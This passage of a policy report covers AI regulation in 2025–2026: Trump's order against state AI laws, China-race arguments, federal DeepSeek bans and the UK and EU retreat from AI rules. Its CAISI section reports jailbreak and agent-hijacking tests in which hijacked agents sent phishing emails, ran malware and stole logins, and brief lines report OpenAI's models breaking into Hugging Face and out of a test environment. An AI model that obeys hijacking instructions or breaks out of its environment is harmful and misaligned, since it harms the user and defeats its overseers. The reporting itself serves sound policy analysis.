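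Trump relied on lawsuits and federal money to act without Congress. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue, for example, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations override it. The second argument was hard to make because there were few federal rules on AI. Challenged laws would stay in force unless a court blocked them.

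The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any that make models alter truthful outputs, or that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The disclosure wording could cover SB 53. An earlier draft called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, but Trump did not mention the law in the signed order.

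States with laws on the list would lose their "non-deployment" money from the $42 billion broadband programme, which was the money left after paying to build the networks. Trump limited this condition to what federal law allowed, so a state could still challenge it in court. Cruz had tried to use broadband money in a similar way in June. Trump also told other agencies to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that did not pass such laws, or that agreed not to enforce them while they received the money.

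The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. It directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models change truthful answers. The July AI Action Plan had already proposed using grants and the FCC against state laws, so much of the order carried out an existing plan.

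Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was to leave in place state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and state rules on their own use of AI. The child safety exemption addressed one of the objections that had helped defeat the moratorium in July.

States kept passing laws despite the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. By June 2026 Illinois had a frontier safety law too, and Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had signed a broad AI law that the industry had asked him to veto.

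### A conservative reply

Five days after Trump signed the order, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank close to many Republicans, published a direct reply to the China argument. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Heritage researcher Dorsey (2025) accepted that America was in a race, but thought that winning it depended on getting people to use AI as well as on building it first. She wrote that China's government can order people to adopt a technology, while America has to persuade them.

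She cited a survey in which 83% of people in China saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in America. In another survey, 81% said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. She argued that removing state protections without a federal replacement would therefore slow adoption and hurt America in the race with China. Dorsey wanted Congress to pass federal standards first and only then override conflicting state laws.

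Her argument is strongest for products used by the public, such as chatbots for children or software that screens job applicants. The surveys are weaker evidence than she suggests, because people who say they would trust a regulated product may use an unregulated one anyway. The Chinese figure also shows that people there like AI, which is different from the government forcing them to use it. Someone who thinks the race will be decided inside a few laboratories, by AI systems that speed up AI research, has little reason to care how many Americans trust chatbots.

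### The order Trump postponed

In May 2026 the China argument reached the president directly. Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, with the heads of AI companies beside him. Officials worried that powerful models, such as Anthropic's unreleased Mythos, could help attackers break into computer systems.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft under which the National Security Agency would lead classified tests to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government and selected partners early access, so that they could find and fix software weaknesses before anyone used the model to exploit them. The draft allowed up to 90 days for the government's review. Participation was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out any licensing requirement.

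Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order, that America was leading China, and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

People close to the decision gave other reasons. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly warned Trump that voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice, slow American developers and hand China the lead. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing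 of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the signing. That could explain a change of date, but not Trump's complaints about the text.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, twelve days later, though he had said in May that the earlier text threatened the country's lead in AI. The main change Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* is a shorter review window, cut from 90 days to 30. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as part of his effort to make America the global leader in AI.

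The shorter window fits a concern about speed. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but acknowledged that a laboratory that waits 90 days releases its model later than one that doesn't. That delay is much longer than any in SB 53. But participation was voluntary, so a company that thought a three-month wait would make it lose the race could have declined. Sacks argued that voluntary schemes tend to become mandatory, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a similar complaint about the version Trump signed.

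China may therefore have been one reason for the shorter window. If Trump had been acting only on a dislike of regulation, he could have dropped the order altogether. But he was also under pressure to sign it from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and from Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies, who wanted mandatory testing. It is much harder to show that China caused the postponement, because Trump's dislike of regulation and the calls from people he trusted might have been enough to cause it.

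### Brakes and a dialogue with Beijing

In September 2026 Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and on the 25th the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next day Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he later vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never "stifle" AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

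These positions are compatible because a channel for discussing incidents does not limit what developers may build. The talks weaken one form of the China argument, that America must reject limits because Beijing would never discuss them. If the two countries agreed on the same limits and could verify compliance, the complaint that rules slow only American companies would no longer apply. Neither government had promised anything like that in September.

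### From a ban to a federal minimum

The White House published its proposals for a federal AI law on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in the House. It would have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models, but not those on how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

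The draft would also have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks, defined by the same 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage as in SB 53. Companies could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress would have replaced California's rules with very similar federal ones, which makes sense for companies whose main complaint is having to deal with several states, but would be odd for anyone who believed that the duties themselves would let China win. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, because states could not have gone further than Congress.

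Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covered only developers training models above 10²⁶ operations, and would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan announced that she was changing this to "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force.

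Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question did not separate worries about safety from worries about electricity bills, and we can't infer voters' views on China from it. A new bipartisan House caucus promised to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, so supporters of regulation could also use the language of the race.

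The technology industry still wanted a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and its case for economic growth does not depend on competition with China. Trahan's new version would impose federal duties on companies and still allow states to impose stricter ones. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, and she was considering going ahead without him.

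## Which regulation did rivalry with China support?

In December 2025 Congress passed an annual defence bill that banned the Chinese company DeepSeek from the Pentagon's systems. Congress left preemption of state AI laws out of the bill despite warnings about China, so American companies remained subject to those laws.

The Pentagon's IT agency began blocking access to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, the day after the DeepSeek stock sell-off, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from their devices. Texas banned the app on state government devices at the end of January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* also lists Tennessee. The state bans covered only state-owned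 devices, so officials could still use DeepSeek on their own phones.

### The bills and what became of them

Two members of the House, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, proposed a federal version in February 2025. They feared that the Chinese government would use the DeepSeek app for surveillance and misinformation, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules for removing the app from federal agencies. Law enforcement, national security work and security research could be exempt. The bill was still in a House committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*.

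Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research with Chinese organisations or investing in Chinese AI companies. The import ban could apply to a student who downloads DeepSeek's model weights. Congress has not passed the bill.

Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, sponsored the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep AI models from every "foreign adversary" out of federal systems. In October 2026, he was still describing what the bill would do "if passed" (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

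The clause that did become law is Section 1532 of the defence act. It gave the defence secretary 30 days to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its backer High-Flyer from the department, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. Contractors may not use this AI in their work for the Pentagon. The secretary only has to consider a ban on AI from other Chinese AI companies. He can waive the prohibitions for purposes such as research or a critical mission. The same act bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

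Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, then ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. He signed the order on 24 July 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made it public in October (MeriTalk, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*). The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Contractors who find any of these products in their government work must report it within three business days (The Legal 500, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026). Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

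The federal government had therefore done most of what Gottheimer and LaHood wanted without passing their bill. But the bans mostly targeted one company, while American businesses were adopting models from several others. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and the coding company Anysphere built its main model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In November 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, recommended banning all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

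They cited Huawei as a precedent. A House committee warned about the company's telecoms equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that AI models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, alter it and sell it under another name.

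But a ban on private use of Chinese AI would be difficult. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that banning freely available models could violate the First Amendment. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security says officials may also worry about harming start-ups that depend on these models. Both prefer rules that discourage government suppliers from using Chinese AI.

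### What the Select Committee found

Much of the case against DeepSeek came from a bipartisan report that Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on China, published in April 2025. According to the committee's summary, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the report accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using Nvidia chips, some of them export-controlled. It recommended that the federal government be banned from buying Chinese models, and that a federal agency develop security standards for frontier developers to protect their models against theft and copying.

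Some of the committee's evidence was weaker than its language suggested. The committee linked DeepSeek's website to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, but acknowledged that the extent of data transmission "remains unconfirmed". The report said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on politically sensitive topics, but the press release applied that figure to DeepSeek's responses in general, which is a far larger claim.

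The committee relied heavily on DeepSeek's competitors for information about copying. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, which they could use for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities around Chinese AI* called this complaint ironic, because OpenAI and other American companies face lawsuits for allegedly taking protected work to train their own models. It also noted that many American social media apps contain tracking tools like DeepSeek's.

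### What CAISI tested

CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, and published the results on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies.

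The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

When the testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

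The jailbreaking and hijacking results matter most for a company that wants to run the model on its own servers, because they don't depend on where DeepSeek stores data. But CAISI tested only one Chinese developer's models, so the results can't show that Chinese models in general are less safe. A model from an American start-up that put as little work into safeguards might do just as badly. Commerce Secretary Lutnick nevertheless said the evaluation shows why relying on "foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

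The comparison also calls for caution because outsiders cannot fully repeat the tests that used private benchmarks, and because only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, has public weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can try to train its safeguards away, so its resistance to jailbreaks offers less protection than that of a model users can reach only through its developer.

Later evidence gives less support to the finding on price. By November 2026, the two House committees were reporting that American companies chose Chinese models partly because they were cheap, and that no American open model offered what buyers wanted at that price.

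### Privacy and security abroad

Other governments also restricted DeepSeek, but for different reasons. Italy banned it nationwide on privacy grounds, and Australia and Taiwan blocked it on government devices, according to GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, The Korea Times reported.

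A data protection rule limits what any company may do with people's information. Italy's regulator had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and lifted the block after OpenAI made changes. DeepSeek could in principle make changes too. A security ban is based on Chinese law, which lets the state demand data from companies, and DeepSeek can't fix that by rewriting its privacy policy. The Australian and Taiwanese bans were security bans, and they didn't apply to private users because their purpose was to protect government information. The South Korean ministries were worried about both data protection and security.

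Both concerns are strongest for DeepSeek's own app, which sends what users type to servers in China. They are much weaker for a downloaded model on an American server. Airbnb, for instance, said that it ran Chinese models only through approved US-based providers. DHS covered such products partly out of concern that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CAISI's hijacking tests support the concern about vulnerabilities, but the fact that a model is easy to trick doesn't show that somebody planted a back door.

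### What OpenAI wanted

In March 2025, OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan compared DeepSeek to Huawei. Lehane called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and wrote that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models "to cause harm", which made them risky in critical infrastructure. He also listed possible security conditions for data centres in friendly countries, including a ban on Chinese equipment and on Chinese models that violated privacy and created security risks. This proposal was narrower than the title of MLex's report, *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025), suggested.

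OpenAI had a commercial interest in such a ban, since DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of what OpenAI charged for o1. American developers also feared that distilled copies would undercut their prices and take customers, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The report describes an April 2026 House bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copied American models this way and consider sanctions against them.

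OpenAI asked for restrictions on Chinese models in the same 15 pages in which it asked for relief from state rules on frontier model security. Both requests would have helped its business, but that doesn't make the distillation accusation false. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* reported that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

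### Rules for Chinese companies only?

OpenAI's submission suggests that framing AI as a race with China affects whom people want to regulate, rather than turning them against regulation in general. The Trump administration similarly banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies while it was trying to overturn state AI laws. Moolenaar praised the ban as a "commonsense AI guardrail".

Other politicians wanted rules for both Chinese and American companies. Hawley proposed cutting American AI off from China and also opposed the moratorium on state laws. Governor Hochul of New York banned DeepSeek on state devices and signed the RAISE Act ten months later.

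The race frame also produced less regulation here than it might seem. Most of the measures that took effect bar government bodies and their suppliers from using certain software. None is AI safety regulation as this report defines it, because none requires a developer to test a model or disclose its risks. Someone who opposes all such requirements can still object to the Pentagon using a Chinese chatbot, just as a company can ban an app on its own laptops without wanting a law against it. The bans therefore show that the race frame is compatible with restrictions on Chinese products, but they are weak evidence that its supporters would accept binding rules for American developers.

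Section 1533 of the defence act comes a little closer to AI safety regulation, because it covers American systems too. It requires the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing all its major AI systems, including testing procedures and security requirements. Lawfare, a website on national security law, contrasts this with the department's own strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the section governs what the Pentagon does as a customer, so it places no duty on developers that don't sell to the Pentagon.

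### The risks American models share

Several of DHS's reasons for its order had little to do with China. It warned that DeepSeek could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of DHS's privacy and data collection concerns could also apply to American models.

DHS had already acted on the general risk in May 2025, when it told staff to use an internal tool instead of commercial ones such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security cuts off access to ChatGPT and other commercial AI*. The department might therefore have kept its own employees off DeepSeek even if the company had not been Chinese. DeepSeek's Chinese origin does explain why the 2026 order singled out one developer, covered every civilian agency and extended to products built on its models.

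A ban by country of origin makes sense when the danger is that Beijing will demand data, because no test of a model can rule that out. It is less suited to jailbreaking and hijacking, which a federal agency could address by refusing to buy any model that failed a set test, wherever it came from. Officials would need tests they trusted and would have to update them often, but this approach would also catch careless American developers.

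The bans do even less to stop people from using a model to attack others. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The House committees warn that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. Removing the model from federal computers would not stop a criminal from downloading it. The committees cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their computers a year and a half earlier.

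American models can do similar damage. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but no federal law required the company to withhold it. In July 2026, the same month Mullin signed his order against DeepSeek, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

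## Why did the UK and the EU retreat from AI rules?

In 2025 and 2026 the British government put off a promised law on frontier models, while the EU withdrew a proposal on liability and postponed part of the AI Act. European leaders worried about falling behind in AI, mostly behind the United States. Slow growth and American trade pressure also gave them reasons to want lighter rules.

### Britain's plan for growth

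The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same month, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, asked Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chairs a public research agency, to write a plan for using AI. The government published the plan on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1. Kyle told Parliament that the promise to "grow a faster, fairer economy" had shaped the government's approach to AI, according to UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025).

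Clifford also made an economic case for AI. In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published by Britain's technology department (DSIT), he wrote that it was hard to imagine how the country could achieve the highest sustained growth in the G7, as Labour hoped, without embracing AI. He wanted at least twenty times as much public computing capacity by 2030, zones where data centres would get power and planning permission faster, and a government unit that could invest in frontier companies. He cited an estimate, from a consultancy's report on Google's impact in the UK, that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

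Clifford spent only about three pages on regulation. He called Britain's light approach "a source of strength relative to other more regulated jurisdictions". He suggested that if existing regulators did too little for innovation, a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" could issue trial licences that override their rules for some AI products. But he also thought it essential to "act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated", and he did not ask the government to drop its frontier bill. His main condition was that any such law should preserve the trust that the AI Safety Institute had built up. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), ministers promised to set out their approach to regulation.

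Clifford's advice therefore doesn't explain why the bill never appeared. The growth strategy might explain it, because ministers were counting on AI companies to invest in Britain and so had a reason not to annoy them.

### From safety to security

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would get a new team to study criminal misuse. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

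If the work was staying the same, the new name was mainly a message. It was partly for investors, since Kyle presented an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services in the same announcement, and he talked about growth as much as about danger. It may also have been for Washington, since the government said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", two subjects Vance had just raised. The Trump administration did not rename its own institute until June, so Britain was not copying an American decision.

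Ministers did not mention China in the announcement. Kyle gave Parliament the same explanation ten days later and repeated it in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). The closest he came to mentioning China was a promise to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", in the statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). That promise would cover DeepSeek's models, but it is a reason for more testing.

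Some people feared that after the renaming, the institute would stop studying how AI systems might escape human control. Kyle's statement is somewhat reassuring, because in it he warns that risks may come "from the models themselves" and not just from people misusing them. The renaming did not repeal any law. The institute had never been able to require a developer to hand over a model, and the frontier bill was supposed to change that.

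### Why the frontier bill kept slipping

The bill would have required companies to give the institute their models for testing. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing anonymous Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed it until the summer at the earliest. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* covers the Guardian's report. One source said there were still "no hard proposals" for the legislation. Another suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers held it back because it could make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The sources also described fear of a backlash from the Trump administration.

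These accounts are hard to reconcile, since a finished bill would itself be a hard proposal. Perhaps officials had drafted a bill that ministers had not agreed to. If a draft existed before Christmas, it predated R1's release, although R1 could still have made ministers more reluctant to introduce the bill. None of the reported reasons mentions R1 or China.

The AI bill had already been delayed, which Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* attributes to a desire to align with American policy and avoid deterring AI companies. By June the government was planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. Its plan to let AI companies train on creative works unless the owners objected had infuriated musicians and writers, and the House of Lords had spent weeks fighting the plan during debates on a data bill. A government source told the Guardian, as quoted in Tech Monitor, that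 ministers hoped to use the AI bill "to find a solution on copyright". Adding copyright made the bill much harder to pass, because a testing duty for a few laboratories now had to wait for a settlement between the entire technology and creative industries.

It is plausible that Britain delayed its AI bill to please Washington. Trump had called the EU's fines on technology companies "a form of taxation" in January, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, and Britain was trying to escape his tariffs on cars and steel. It had also just refused to sign the Paris declaration. But the bill did not come back after Britain reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. Ministers may have feared that Trump would reopen the deal, or they may have had enough reasons of their own not to revive the bill. The evidence about Washington also comes largely from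 unnamed people speaking to one newspaper, and someone in the Labour Party who wanted the bill would find it easy to blame Trump.

Ministers gave a vaguer explanation in public. In a December 2025 debate, one told MPs that the government's approach to AI laws would "balance growth and safety" and "remain adaptable" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). He also promoted an "AI growth lab", which would relax certain regulations for companies testing new products under supervision.

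### Where the bill stands in late 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, and he too had not introduced a frontier AI bill by the start of December. Pressure on him grew after the summer, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it had no government support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

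Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to lawyers, and John Buyers of the firm CMS said the minister was overstating the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed works risks a lawsuit from their owners, but no law forbids the training. Even if Narayan were right, a ban on building such systems in Britain would not stop companies from building them in California or Hangzhou and selling them to British users.

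Later that month Narayan sounded more willing. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The government was only considering whether to require anyone to report AI incidents, and the duty might fall on the hospitals or power companies that were attacked rather than the company whose model carried out the attack.

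The government may get powers over developers by another route. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that ministers had added a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, Britain could gain much of what the frontier bill was meant to provide. But on 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* listed the cybersecurity bill's duties for essential services, data centres and IT providers without mentioning the clause. Burnham asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations. He wanted other countries to agree on guardrails during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

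The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought this was not enough. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, or that anybody acts when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the regulator would be able to pause dangerous training and block a release. Ministers had used growth as a reason to wait, but the committee expected safeguards to help growth because businesses would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it.

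### The Draghi report

Unlike the UK, the EU already had an AI law when it began to retreat. The AI Act had been in force for about a month when Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness in September 2024. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had asked him for it a year earlier.

Draghi's starting point was that real disposable income per person had grown almost twice as fast in the United States as in the EU since 2000. He blamed mostly weak productivity, especially in technology, where only four of the world's fifty largest companies were European. He estimated that Europe needed up to €800 billion of extra investment a year, and wanted it to complete its single market, raise more venture capital and lower energy prices.

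Regulation was one part of this diagnosis. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He criticised the AI Act's extra duties for models above a computing threshold, which he said some models had already passed. Overlapping rules in 27 countries are a real problem for start-ups, and would be even without competition from China. But most of Draghi's remedies were about money, energy and markets. He did not show how much of the income gap came from AI rules, and nearly all of the gap had opened before the EU had any.

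### The liability directive

The Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive in its 2025 work programme, dated 11 February, the day Vance spoke in Paris. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue when an AI system caused harm. Someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects, for example, usually can't see how the program works. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and in some cases could have presumed that the company's fault caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise.

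The Commission's stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement" among the governments and the European Parliament. The proposal had made little progress, and some governments considered it unnecessary because the EU had just updated its law on defective products to cover software. But that law deals mainly with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the rejected job applicant much. Axel Voss, the German MEP in charge of the proposal, wanted to keep it and blamed industry lobbying.

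Vance's speech came too late to have prompted the withdrawal. Earlier American pressure could have, since Trump had attacked European fines in January. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the Financial Times that week that Brussels was cutting rules to encourage investment in AI, not because of Trump or American companies. She could hardly have said otherwise in public, but the stalled negotiations and the Draghi report make her account believable. The directive was also easy to give up, because dropping a stalled proposal does not require a vote.

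### "Stop the clock"

European companies began complaining about the AI Act before it became law. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies such as Renault, Heineken and Airbus, signed a letter saying the draft would endanger Europe's "competitiveness and technological sovereignty". In September 2024 Meta organised another letter. Its signatories, including Spotify and Ericsson, complained mostly about inconsistent decisions on whether companies could train models on Europeans' data.

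In the most influential letter, dated 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the delay to cover the duties for high-risk uses, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due within a month of the letter. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapped. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause.

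The companies had a good practical point about the high-risk duties, because the technical standards for meeting them were late. The Act requires, for example, that a system for screening job applicants be accurate and allow human oversight, but it leaves the details to these standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without the standards, a company would have to guess how accurate its system needed to be, spend money on that guess, and perhaps start again when the standards came out. Many governments had also failed to appoint the authorities meant to enforce the rules.

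In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked for a pause because the standards were missing. In September, Draghi said the EU should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks.

American pressure was growing over the same months. In April the US mission to the EU had objected to a draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August the US and the EU published the terms of a trade deal, in which both promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". A few days later Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. He said such rules gave "a complete pass" to China's largest technology companies, but he was demanding that Europe stop costing American companies money.

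### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, less than five months after refusing a pause, the Commission proposed pausing the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules would apply once standards and guidance were available, or on fixed final dates if they were not. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, which was also meant to simplify data protection and cybersecurity rules. The Commission expected the package to save businesses and governments up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

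The European Parliament and the member states replaced this flexible start with fixed dates. Duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. Although the law was meant to reduce burdens, it also added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

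It is unclear why the Commission changed its mind between July and November. The standards were still late, which gave it a defensible reason for a delay, and several governments now wanted one. The Financial Times reported in November that officials had discussed changes to the Act with the Trump administration. The Commission's proposal evidently did not satisfy the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who told European ministers in Brussels five days later that they would have to change their digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

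Missing standards explain the delay best, because they account for which duties the EU postponed. But in the same package, the Commission also proposed permanently weakening companies' duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use, and that duty didn't depend on any missing standard. The likelier reason for that proposal is a general wish to cut costs for business.

### The duties that stayed

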